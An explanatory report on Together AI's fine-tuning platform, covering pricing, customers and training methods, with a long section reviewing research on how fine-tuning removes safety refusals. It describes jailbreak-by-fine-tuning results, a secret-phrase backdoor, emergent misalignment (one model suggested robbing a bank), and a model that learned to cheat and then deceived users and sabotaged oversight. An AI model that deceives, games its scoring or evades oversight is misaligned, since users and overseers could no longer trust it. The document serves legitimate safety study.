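# Together AI's fine-tuning platform and the safety of customized open-weight models

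## What is Together AI's fine-tuning service, and who uses it?

Together AI is an American cloud company that runs and trains AI models for other businesses. It specializes in language models that anyone can download. Vipul Ved Prakash, Ce Zhang, Percy Liang and Chris Ré founded it in June 2022, according to Contrary Research's *Together AI*. It raised $800 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $8.3 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (2026). In *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026), the company claims thousands of customers, including Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

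Together AI's fine-tuning service lets customers retrain a model on their own examples. RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a Stanford guide, calls this a managed service, meaning that the customer uploads a dataset and Together supplies the machines to train the model and run it afterwards.

### Open weights, fine-tuning and safety training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone may download it, and the licence usually permits changes. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Together often calls such models "open-source", although their developers commonly keep the training data private.

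Take a hotel chain that wants a model to answer guests' emails. A model straight from its developer will write fluent replies, but in the wrong tone, and some may offer refunds that the chain does not give. So the chain collects 5,000 old emails with the replies its best staff wrote, and pays for a training job that adjusts the model until its replies resemble theirs. This is fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, to change how it behaves. The model at the start of the job is the base model. (Developers often use "base" more narrowly, for a model that has only learned to continue text. Together has offered some of those for fine-tuning too, such as DeepSeek-V3-Base.)

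The hotel would more likely start from a version that has had safety training, in which a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. The hotel doesn't want to change that behaviour, and its emails contain nothing about it. The main safety question about a service like this one is whether the model will still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning.

### How the service grew

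By November 2024, customers could already fine-tune models through an API, by sending instructions from their own software. That month, *Fine-tuning API* (Ryabinin, Chumachenko and colleagues) announced support for training on conversations and, with two Llama 3.1 models, on examples of up to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Before 17 April 2025, starting a job took some programming. That day the company opened a browser page where customers could upload data, choose settings and start training, according to Together AI's *Together Fine-Tuning Platform, Now With Preference Optimization and Continued Training* (2025). The same update added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It also let customers start a new job from a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from an earlier one, so they could keep training a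 model as new data came in. Developers could now also mark individual messages for the training to ignore while keeping them as context, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A company can use this to keep a bad reply in a chat log without teaching the model to imitate it.

In September 2025 Together AI extended the service to models above 100 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. It also connected the service to the Hugging Face Hub, a website where companies and hobbyists publish models. Customers could start from a model on the Hub and save their fine-tuned version there, though Together described the feature as experimental. This link probably matters more for safety than the higher size limit, because many models on the Hub are already fine-tuned copies of other models. A customer can therefore start from a model whose behaviour a stranger has changed.

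The next large expansion concerned what a model could learn to do. On 18 March 2026 Together AI (2026) added training on:

- tool calls, the structured requests by which a model operates other software, such as a booking system
- reasoning traces, the text that some models produce while working towards an answer
- images combined with text

The company also raised the model size limit to a trillion parameters and began accepting datasets of up to 100 gigabytes. Every model trained at least twice as fast as before, according to the company's own measurements.

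Together Post-Training followed in October 2026 and serves more technical customers, who write the training program themselves and run it on Together's processors. Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the release under 13 October, and Plushcap's *Together AI Blog*, an index of the company's posts, dates the announcement to 19 October. The main addition is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* says, "Rewards and environments are your own code", so customers supply the scoring program and they alone decide what counts as a good answer.

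Customers can also use the new product to train larger models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. On 4 November 2026 Together added K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, one day before offering the unmodified model on its pay-per-token service.

### What a job costs

Together charges for ordinary fine-tuning by the token. Its April 2025 price list grouped models into three sizes. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, cost slightly more than low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. Using DPO with either method cost 2.5 times as much because DPO needs more computation.

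If an email and its reply come to about 500 tokens, the hotel's 5,000 pairs contain 2.5 million tokens, and a job that goes through them four times processes 10 million.

| Model size (parameters) | LoRA, per million tokens | Full, per million tokens | 10 million tokens, LoRA | 10 million tokens, LoRA with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 billion | $0.48 | $0.54 | $4.80 | $12.00 |
| 17 to 69 billion | $1.50 | $1.65 | $15.00 | $37.50 |
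| 70 to 100 billion | $2.90 | $3.20 | $29.00 | $72.50 |

The hotel could have adapted a small model for less than $5. The most expensive combination listed, DPO with full fine-tuning on a model of 70 billion parameters or more, came to $80. There was no minimum charge.

*Together AI Pricing* (2026), a page by the AI vendor Morph, still listed the same rates more than a year later, in July 2026. By then, some large model families, such as DeepSeek and Kimi, had separate prices, which Morph listed as $3 to $100 per million tokens. At those prices, the hotel's 10 million tokens would cost $30 to $1,000.

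On 11 September 2026 Together dropped the size tiers and gave each model its own rates, many of them lower. As of December 2026, the hotel's bill is ten times the chosen model's rate per million tokens. Together AI's *Fine-tuning pricing* lists a minimum of $4.00 per job, with exemptions for some models, so the minimum affects the hotel's bill only if the rate is below 40 cents. Customers can get an estimate before they commit. They pay nothing for a job that fails, and only for the completed steps of a job they cancel.

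Running the finished model costs extra. Together bills by the minute for a dedicated endpoint, a private address on hardware reserved for one customer, until the customer shuts it down. For a job as small as the hotel's, hosting will probably soon cost more than the training did. Together Post-Training charges for each minute that customers hold the processors rather than by the token.

For small models, at least, cost deters almost nobody, careful or careless.

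### Three customers

Together's marketing includes accounts of several companies that use the service. The customers themselves reported the results in these accounts.

Protege AI sells marketing compliance software that reviews companies' advertisements, disclosures and messages to customers against federal rules and those of all 50 American states, according to the company's profile in F4 Fund's *Protege AI automates compliance for large enterprises with AI-powered document review*. The software runs on a model that Protege calls ShieldLlama. Founder Alex Chung said in the April 2025 announcement that clients had "deeply" tuned ShieldLlama to their own "precise risk posture", using continued training. Each client gets a regularly updated version that reflects how much legal risk it will accept. Chung said that neither prompting nor an unmodified open model could match the tuned model's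 accuracy, but gave no figures.

XY.AI Labs, which automates paperwork for healthcare providers, uses the service to train models that read explanation-of-benefits documents, the statements that show what a health insurer paid on a claim. Insurers use very different layouts, and one large provider may have to deal with five or more. According to Together AI's *How XY.AI Labs Built Customer-Specific EOB Parsers with Serverless Fine-Tuning*, XY.AI uses one base model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and trains a separate LoRA adapter (a small file of added weights) for each customer. A run takes 10 to 20 minutes and costs roughly $10, which would pay for about 21 million tokens at the old tier price. Three engineers maintain all the versions.

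XY.AI reports that accuracy rose from 77% to 87%, measured against human experts. The gain cannot all be credited to fine-tuning, because the engineers also improved their prompts, data formats and confidence checks in the same period. The company was already fine-tuning models once or twice a week on its own rented machines before it moved to Together, which allowed several runs a day.

About half of the documents clear a confidence threshold and go through automatically, and people review the rest. Accuracy on the automatic half is around 95%. If those numbers come from the same test as the 87%, the model is only about 79% accurate on the other half, so the human review is needed.

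The third company, Slingshot AI, makes Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. Slingshot describes the model behind Ash as a foundation model for psychology, but its work on Together consisted of fine-tuning existing models. Together AI reports that Slingshot trained "a broad range of open foundation models", first with supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce example answers) on clinical conversations, then with DPO to shape the model's behaviour. Slingshot did other parts of the work elsewhere. In July 2025 it described an earlier phase of training on a large collection of behavioural-health data, and Nebius' *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology* shows that the company also trained and ran Ash on the clusters of Nebius, another cloud provider.

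Slingshot says that with Together it trains models three to seven times a week, up from once, and that its models outperform closed ones costing five times as much. The case study includes no test results to support that comparison. According to the case study, more than 50,000 people are receiving support.

Of the three, Slingshot has the most at stake in how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. It wants a model that pushes back or stays silent at the right times, unlike an assistant trained to be helpful. That means deliberately changing the manner the original developer gave the model, for use in conversations with people who may be in distress.

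### The difference from a closed model

Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning. Customers upload examples in much the same way, but the developer keeps the resulting weights on its own servers, and customers can only query the model. Together customers can download the finished checkpoint and run it anywhere. In *Fine-tune open-source models for real production use*, Together AI promises that data and models remain "fully under your ownership".

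The practical importance of this became clearer in 2026, when OpenAI began closing its own fine-tuning platform in stages. From 7 May 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. From 2 July, OpenAI also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to create new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base model. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* points out that OpenAI's notice uses "deprecated" loosely, because the shutdown comes some time after OpenAI announces the base model's retirement. Customers have no copy of their fine-tuned model to move to another provider.

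Together also frequently retires models. On 3 November 2026 it stopped accepting new Post-Training work on MiniMax M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, but customers who had already trained a version could still download their checkpoints. If a customer's model turns out to be harmful, Together can stop running it on its own machines but cannot recall a copy the customer has already downloaded.

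## How does a customer change a model and put it into use?

Together AI's *Overview* shows that a customer can fine-tune a model from a terminal with three commands, which upload the training data, start the job and check its progress. The customer then downloads the finished model or rents hardware to run it. Customers make most of the decisions before starting the job, when they choose a base model, a kind of training data and a way of updating the weights.

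### From a data file to a finished job

The hotel chain first needs a model to start from. As of December 2026, Together AI offers 29 models for ordinary fine-tuning, all of which have been trained to do more than continue text. The company removed the last model trained only to continue text, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on 11 September 2026.

The catalogue changes quickly. On 29 July 2026 Together removed more than 100 entries, including the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that XY.AI Labs used for its adapters. The suggested replacement is about twice the size. An adapter works only with the base weights it was trained on, so a company in XY.AI's position has to retrain every customer's version when it moves to another model.

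The hotel's old emails contain no reasoning traces, which narrows the choice further. Together offers 19 of the 29 models for training on such traces, and it advises against training a reasoning model without them because that can degrade the model's reasoning. If the hotel follows this advice, ten models remain, and the smallest is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

Before paying for a job, the hotel should check that Together can also host the resulting model. Together AI warns that it can't host every model it can fine-tune. The exceptions are often models with "Reference" in their names, as this Llama has, according to Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model*.

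The hotel next puts its 5,000 pairs into a JSONL file, a text file in which each line holds one guest's email and the staff reply, both labeled by who wrote them. Together also accepts Parquet, a compressed table format, which customers can use for text they have already converted to tokens. After the hotel uploads the file, Together's servers check it and report the line of any format error, such as a missing label.

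The hotel then chooses how many passes the job will make through the data (one by default, 20 at most) and submits it. Most jobs start within an hour, though Together doesn't guarantee it. In a sample log from April 2026, a job on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model made three passes in 72 steps and finished in about 12 minutes, including the time to move the model files.

While the job runs, the customer can watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the example replies. Suppose the next token in a staff reply is "unfortunately" and the model gives it a probability of 20%. The loss for that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. Together averages these losses over many tokens.

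A falling loss can also mean that the model is memorizing the examples. To check for this, the hotel can leave some emails out of the training file and upload them as a second file. Together then measures the loss on those emails too, and can stop the job when that loss no longer improves. It doesn't run these evaluations by default. Even a good result on the second file means only that the model's replies resemble the hotel's emails. The model could have stopped refusing harmful requests without either loss changing.

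Customers can choose whether to compare the tuned model directly with its base model. Together AI's *Fine-tuning quickstart* trains a model on CoQA, a public collection of questions and answers about short passages. In one sample run that Together AI reports, the share of answers exactly matching the expected text rose from 1% to 32%. Much of that gain is probably due to formatting, since CoQA's answers are usually a few words long and an untuned assistant tends to write whole sentences. Many base models aren't available on the pay-per-token service, so customers would have to rent a second endpoint to compare against them.

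### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model's weights mostly sit in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has some with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights each. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and trains a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank. Their product BA is the same size as W₀, so the two can be added. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 weights each, so the job trains 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the number in W₀. B normally starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like its base model until the first update.

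The setting α controls the strength of the correction. By default, Together sets it to twice the rank, so the formula multiplies BA by 2.

LoRA is cheaper because it restricts how training can change the model. At rank 16, every change to the matrix has to be a mixture of the same 16 patterns, while full fine-tuning could use up to 4,096. Sixteen is usually plenty for a change of tone. Together AI recommends LoRA for new projects, for changes of style, format or vocabulary, and for customers who want several versions of one model, so the hotel should start with it. It recommends full fine-tuning when the model's behaviour has to change substantially, or when LoRA still falls short after the customer has raised r and α.

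Together says LoRA trains 0.1% to 1% of a model's weights, which looks low for small models at Together's default settings. The default rank is 64 for 23 of the 29 models. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-64 adapter covering every linear layer has about 168 million weights, or roughly 2% of the model.

Nineteen of the 29 models on the list allow only LoRA, including every DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, gpt-oss and Llama 4 model. All 19 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. On some of these models, customers can train adapters on the experts themselves. Together suggests this for tasks that depend on specialist knowledge.

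### Learning from examples and from pairs

The hotel's job so far uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the default method. Together AI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends it as the starting point for most uses. For conversations, Together computes the loss only on the replies, so the model uses the guest's email as context but isn't trained to write complaints like it.

SFT trains the model only on good replies. If the tuned model still sometimes promises refunds, the hotel can use DPO. Each line of the DPO training file has a guest's email and two replies, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred reply might apologize and explain the policy, and the rejected one might promise a refund.

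DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from the start of the job, called the reference model. Write Δ₊ for the change in the preferred reply's log-probability relative to the reference model, and Δ₋ for the change in the rejected reply's. The loss for the pair is:

loss = −ln σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training raises the preferred reply's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected reply's by 3, the gap between the two changes is 5. With β at its default of 0.1, σ(0.1 × 5) is 0.622, and the loss drops to −ln 0.622, or 0.474.

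The setting β controls how far the model may drift from the reference, with a smaller β allowing larger changes. At β = 0.7, the same gap of 5 brings the loss down to 0.030, which leaves almost nothing to gain, so training soon levels off. At β = 0.1, the gap would have to reach 35 to get the loss that low. Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning* gives 0.05 to 0.9 as the useful range.

The loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two log-probabilities. If the preferred reply's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected reply's by 6, the loss would again be 0.474, even though the model would be less likely than before to write the reply the hotel wants. Together reports the two log-probabilities separately, so a customer can notice this drop. Another setting adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred reply, which pulls its probability back up.

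Customers can also drop the reference model. In reference-free training, the loss compares the two replies' current log-probabilities directly and no longer penalizes drift.

SimPO, a published variant that Together also supports, drops the reference model too. It divides each reply's log-probability by the reply's length in tokens, because every extra token lowers the total. It also adds a margin by which the preferred reply's score should exceed the rejected one's. For example, a preferred reply of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −120 has a lower total than a rejected reply of 50 tokens with −70, but a higher average per token (−1.2 against −1.4).

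Together recommends DPO mainly for refining a model that can already do the task. If the data is very different from what the base model normally writes, the company advises running SFT on the preferred replies first and starting DPO from that checkpoint. This is probably because DPO adjusts how likely the model is to write one given reply relative to another. If the model would almost never write anything like either reply, that adjustment hardly changes what it writes in practice.

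### Reinforcement learning

SFT and DPO both need replies that somebody has already collected. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and the customer's scoring program. It runs on Together Post-Training, which also supports SFT and DPO. Together AI breaks one step of the loop into five calls:

1. Together's machines generate replies with the current model.
2. The customer's program scores them.
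3. Together computes the loss and how each trainable weight affects it.
4. Together updates the weights.
5. Together copies the new weights to the machines that generate replies.

The customer also chooses the loss, which turns scores into updates. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and learns from how they rank against each other (Red Hat, *Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards with Training Hub*, 2026).

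Say the hotel's program gives 1 point to a reply that has the right booking number and promises no refund, and 0 to any other. The model writes four replies and one passes. The standard calculation subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each reply's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43. The passing reply gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training makes the first more likely and the rest less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

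Customers can also use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update, or write their own loss. *RL Training*, Together AI's documentation for its open-source training server, includes an example that sets the PPO limit at 0.2. With that setting, once a token in a good reply is 20% more likely than when the model generated the reply, making it even more likely no longer improves the loss. For tokens in bad replies, the loss stops improving once they are 20% less likely.

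The result depends heavily on the scoring program. If the hotel's program only checked that the word "refund" was absent, a reply offering "your money back" would get full marks, and training would make such replies more common.

The same loop can train agents, models that take several actions in a row. Together generates each turn, and the customer's code runs the tool calls on the customer's own systems and returns the results. To save time, customers can let the model generate new replies while it is still being trained on the previous ones. Those replies come from weights that are one step old, and the loss corrects for the difference. Together recommends starting without this option.

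### Continuing an earlier job

To move from SFT to DPO, the customer starts a new job from the SFT job, giving either that job's ID or a particular checkpoint within it.

If the earlier job used LoRA and the new job has the same LoRA settings, including the rank and α, the new job keeps training the existing adapter. The customer can guarantee this by leaving the settings out, because the new job then inherits them. If any setting differs, Together usually merges the adapter into the base weights first. In the notation above, W₀ + (α/r)BA becomes the new starting matrix, and a new LoRA job trains a new adapter on top of it.

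Together AI notes that a customer can no longer swap out an adapter once it has been merged into the model. The hotel could get the original Llama back by removing an adapter it had continued training. After a merge, removing the newest adapter would only restore the previous version.

Merging isn't possible when the base model allows only LoRA or when the earlier job started from a Hugging Face model. In those cases, Together rejects the new job unless its settings exactly match the earlier job's.

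### Running the model on Together

On Together, the model has to run on a dedicated endpoint to answer guests' emails. When a fine-tuning job finishes, the result appears as a private model in the customer's account, and the customer can put it on an endpoint with one command. The endpoint takes up to 10 minutes to start.

The per-minute charge applies to each running copy of the model, even when nobody is using it. The hotel can stop the charges by reducing the number of copies to zero, which keeps the endpoint for later, or by deleting the endpoint.

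Together AI has discontinued serverless LoRA, which let customers query their adapters on shared hardware and pay per token. It suited businesses with many adapters and little traffic on each. Customers can still attach several adapters to one running copy of a base model, but only if the adapters come from Together Post-Training and the base model supports it. Every other adapter needs its own deployment, so a company with 20 client adapters from ordinary fine-tuning jobs would have to keep 20 deployments running to serve all its clients at once. Retraining the adapters through Post-Training might well be cheaper.

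An endpoint can also host more than one version of a model and divide requests between them. When the hotel has a new version, it could send that version 5% of the emails at first, then 25%, 50% and finally all of them. Together can automatically pause the switch if, for example, response times get worse. The hotel can also test the new version on live requests without sending its answers to guests.

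Customers can upload models they trained elsewhere, but according to Together AI, its new endpoint system accepts only fine-tuned variants of architectures it already serves. The earlier system accepted arbitrary models. Endpoints on that system keep running for now, but customers can't create new ones or restart those that have stopped.

The rule concerns a model's architecture, so a Llama model trained to answer every harmful request is still a fine-tuned variant of Llama. A customer whose model has an unusual architecture can ask Together's sales team for access to a different product, which runs the customer's own software container.

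### Downloading the weights

The customer can instead download the model. After a full fine-tuning job, the download contains the complete set of weights. After a LoRA job, the customer can usually choose between the adapter alone and a merged version. The adapter is often a few hundred megabytes, according to RCpedia, but it needs a copy of the base model to run. The merged version includes the base weights and runs by itself. For the hotel's 8-billion-parameter Llama, the merged version would be about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight.

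Together never produces merged weights for models that allow only LoRA, so the customer downloads the adapter and gets the base model from its developer's public release. With or without merged weights, the files work with common open-source software such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, on another cloud provider's machines or on a computer in the hotel's office.

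## Does fine-tuning weaken a model's safety behaviour?

Fine-tuning usually weakens a model's safety behaviour, but how much varies widely. In two sets of experiments, training on just ten harmful examples made each of seven models comply with at least half of the harmful requests in a test. Harmless data also weakened refusals, slightly in some tests and badly in others.

No published study seems to have measured a model's safety before and after training on Together's service. The evidence comes from researchers who used the same training methods elsewhere, on their own machines or OpenAI's. Together supports fine-tuning for some of the models they tested, such as Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss.

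### Training on harmful examples

Much of the later work builds on *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and applied full fine-tuning to Llama-2-7b-Chat. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers that got a 5, the most harmful score.

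| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of total obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

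The job with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, and Llama needed only five updates to its weights.

The safety behaviour of newer models is no more resistant to fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) used LoRA to train five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on ten harmful examples each. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, then ranged from 67.5% to 79% on three public test sets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model the hotel would probably choose, it was 69% to 75%, up from about 7% before training.

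A larger model with extensive safety training can lose its refusals too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts, while it kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They used OpenAI's own training system, so the result doesn't show how easily a Together customer could do the same. They also tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

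### Training on harmless examples

The Alpaca and Dolly results matter more for a customer like the hotel. Qi and colleagues deleted the safety-related examples from both datasets to imitate a customer who takes no precautions, and the hotel's emails contain no such examples either.

Later experiments found different amounts of damage from such data. When Asif and Amiri trained Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, medical questions or general instructions, attack success rose to between 33% and 39.5%. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, trained a Llama 3 8B model on 1,000 problems from the same maths collection, and afterwards only 2.2% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful. They had done the model's safety training themselves, and they used different test prompts and a different judge, any of which could explain part of the gap.

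The choice of test can matter that much. Qi's team also tested the Alpaca-trained Llama 2 on a public set of prompts, counting any answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful. The harmful rate was 5.2%, compared with 16.1% on the first test.

Training settings matter too. The 16.1% came from Meta's recommended settings, with 128 examples per update. The figure rose to 46.4% with 16 examples per update and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 2.5 times as high. More passes through the data made little difference.

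Fine-tuning the same model repeatedly with the same settings can produce copies that differ in safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested this for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They used LoRA on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, with equal amounts of Alpaca and Dolly data, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case. At the most extreme, one copy of Llama complied with 73% of the requests and another, trained with a different seed, complied with 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Many claimed improvements from safety methods are no larger than that, so a single training run is weak evidence for them.

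The study is less useful for measuring how much safety training the models lost. It describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the base versions, which were trained only to continue text. If the researchers used those versions, part of the rise may have come from the models learning to follow instructions.

Fraser's team also measured the toxicity of the answers the models gave when they complied with requests for hate speech, using a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1. After training on Dolly, the Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average and more varied, while the Llama model's average barely changed. When asked for insults to use against a relative, the Llama model produced a vague remark about the economy that scored 0.04, and the Mistral model produced abuse that scored 0.90. The benchmark counted both as failures, so a rising compliance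 rate can include many harmless answers.

One of their experiments suggests why even harmless data can weaken safety. They had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. The model ended up far less harmful than when it was trained on the original answers, so the damage probably comes from content or formatting that is new to the model. A hotel that fine-tunes a model to teach it a house style is also training it on something new.

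To look for the cause, Asif and Amiri identified a few directions in Llama's internal activity that are associated with refusing. Over 1,000 steps of standard fine-tuning, the strength with which harmful prompts activated these directions fell by about a third, while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%.

Fine-tuning results from a researcher's own machines may not carry over to a commercial service. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets through OpenAI, the model became safer. They saw a mention of a safety evaluation in OpenAI's job log and suspected that the company had added protections they couldn't see.

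### LoRA, full fine-tuning and DPO

Qi and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 and found little sign that LoRA does less damage to safety, although it changes far fewer weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the share of answers rated most harmful was 80.6% with LoRA and 80.0% with full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, LoRA looked worse, at 25.2% against 16.1%.

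However, the LoRA job on Alpaca used 16 examples per update, while the full job used 128. When the researchers repeated full fine-tuning with 16 examples per update, the rate was 23.6%, almost the same as LoRA's. The learning rates still differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a customer should worry more about the settings than about the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

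None of these studies compares SFT with DPO. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of safety loss in published models, drew its 14 test models from a pool that included SFT, LoRA and DPO versions. Those versions also differ in their data and purpose, and some are unsafe by design, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the training method. In principle, DPO's frozen reference model limits drift, but the loss function measures drift only on the replies in the training pairs. The hotel's pairs are about refunds, so DPO may not protect refusals on other subjects.

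### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow task can cause broadly harmful behaviour, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In early 2025 they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, then tested how general the effect is. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 questions that might bring out malicious behaviour.

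The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally. Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every area, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. One copy, trained on bad car-maintenance advice, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

A few careless replies among the hotel's 5,000 emails probably wouldn't cause this misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad data, it became visible when about 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or about 75% of the code was insecure. Wang's team warned that these are not safe limits, because other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

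Reinforcement learning produced the same effect. When the researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, the model became broadly misaligned. Customers of Together Post-Training write their own scoring programs, so they could cause this by mistake. Few would write a program that consistently rewards bad advice, but they are more likely to write one that the model can cheat. In a preliminary OpenAI experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but it did deceive users and sabotage oversight more often.

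One of the two main explanations is that the model learned to imitate villains and other morally dubious characters from its original training text, and that training on bad answers makes it act like them. Wang's team found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that normally accompanies such characters' speech. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it improved the behaviour of models that fine-tuning had misaligned.

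Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on bad data mainly erodes earlier safety training. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the original text-continuation model, the developer's instruction-tuned version, and a copy of the instruction-tuned version further trained on insecure code. The instruction-tuned version gave a sample harmful reply a very low probability. The original model and the insecure-code copy gave it similar, much higher probabilities, as if the insecure code had returned the model to its state before instruction tuning.

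Erosion of safety training probably doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning can make a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and so had little safety training to lose. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

The damage was mostly easy to reverse. Wang's team further trained the GPT-4o copy that had been trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same number of correct health advice examples lowered the score to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the secure code examples did. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to normal even after several hundred examples. A Together customer could try the same repair by starting a new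 SFT job from the damaged checkpoint.

### Preserving refusals during training

The simplest protection is to add examples of refusals to the training file. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to the Alpaca data, about one for every 200 ordinary examples, the share of GPT-3.5's answers rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better. The share before any fine-tuning was 5.5%, so most of the increase remained.

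Refusal examples helped more against harmful data. Mixing 100 of them with 100 harmful examples cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. But refusal examples can also hide harmful behaviour. In another test, the researchers put a secret phrase into each of the 100 harmful examples and again added 100 refusals. The resulting model's rate was 4.2%, close to normal, on requests without the phrase, and 63.3% on requests with it.

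Ham and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 8B, using 1,000 training examples, up to half of them harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers after training, and the model's accuracy on maths problems when 10% of the data was harmful.

| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of a safety-trained model | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% | 39.9% |
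| The same, with refusal examples added | 1.0% | 6.4% | 30.9% | 53.7% | 42.2% |
| Safety and task training together, from a model with no safety training | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 47.9% |
| Refusal-Teacher | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 49.0% |

The researchers' own method, Refusal-Teacher, also starts from a model without safety training and uses a second, safety-trained model as a teacher. The teacher removes training examples it classifies as harmful and teaches the first model to refuse. Most of the safety gain comes from removing the harmful examples. When the researchers filtered the data with a guard model instead, ordinary fine-tuning also stayed below 2%. The teacher's main advantage over that simpler approach is better accuracy on the customer's task.

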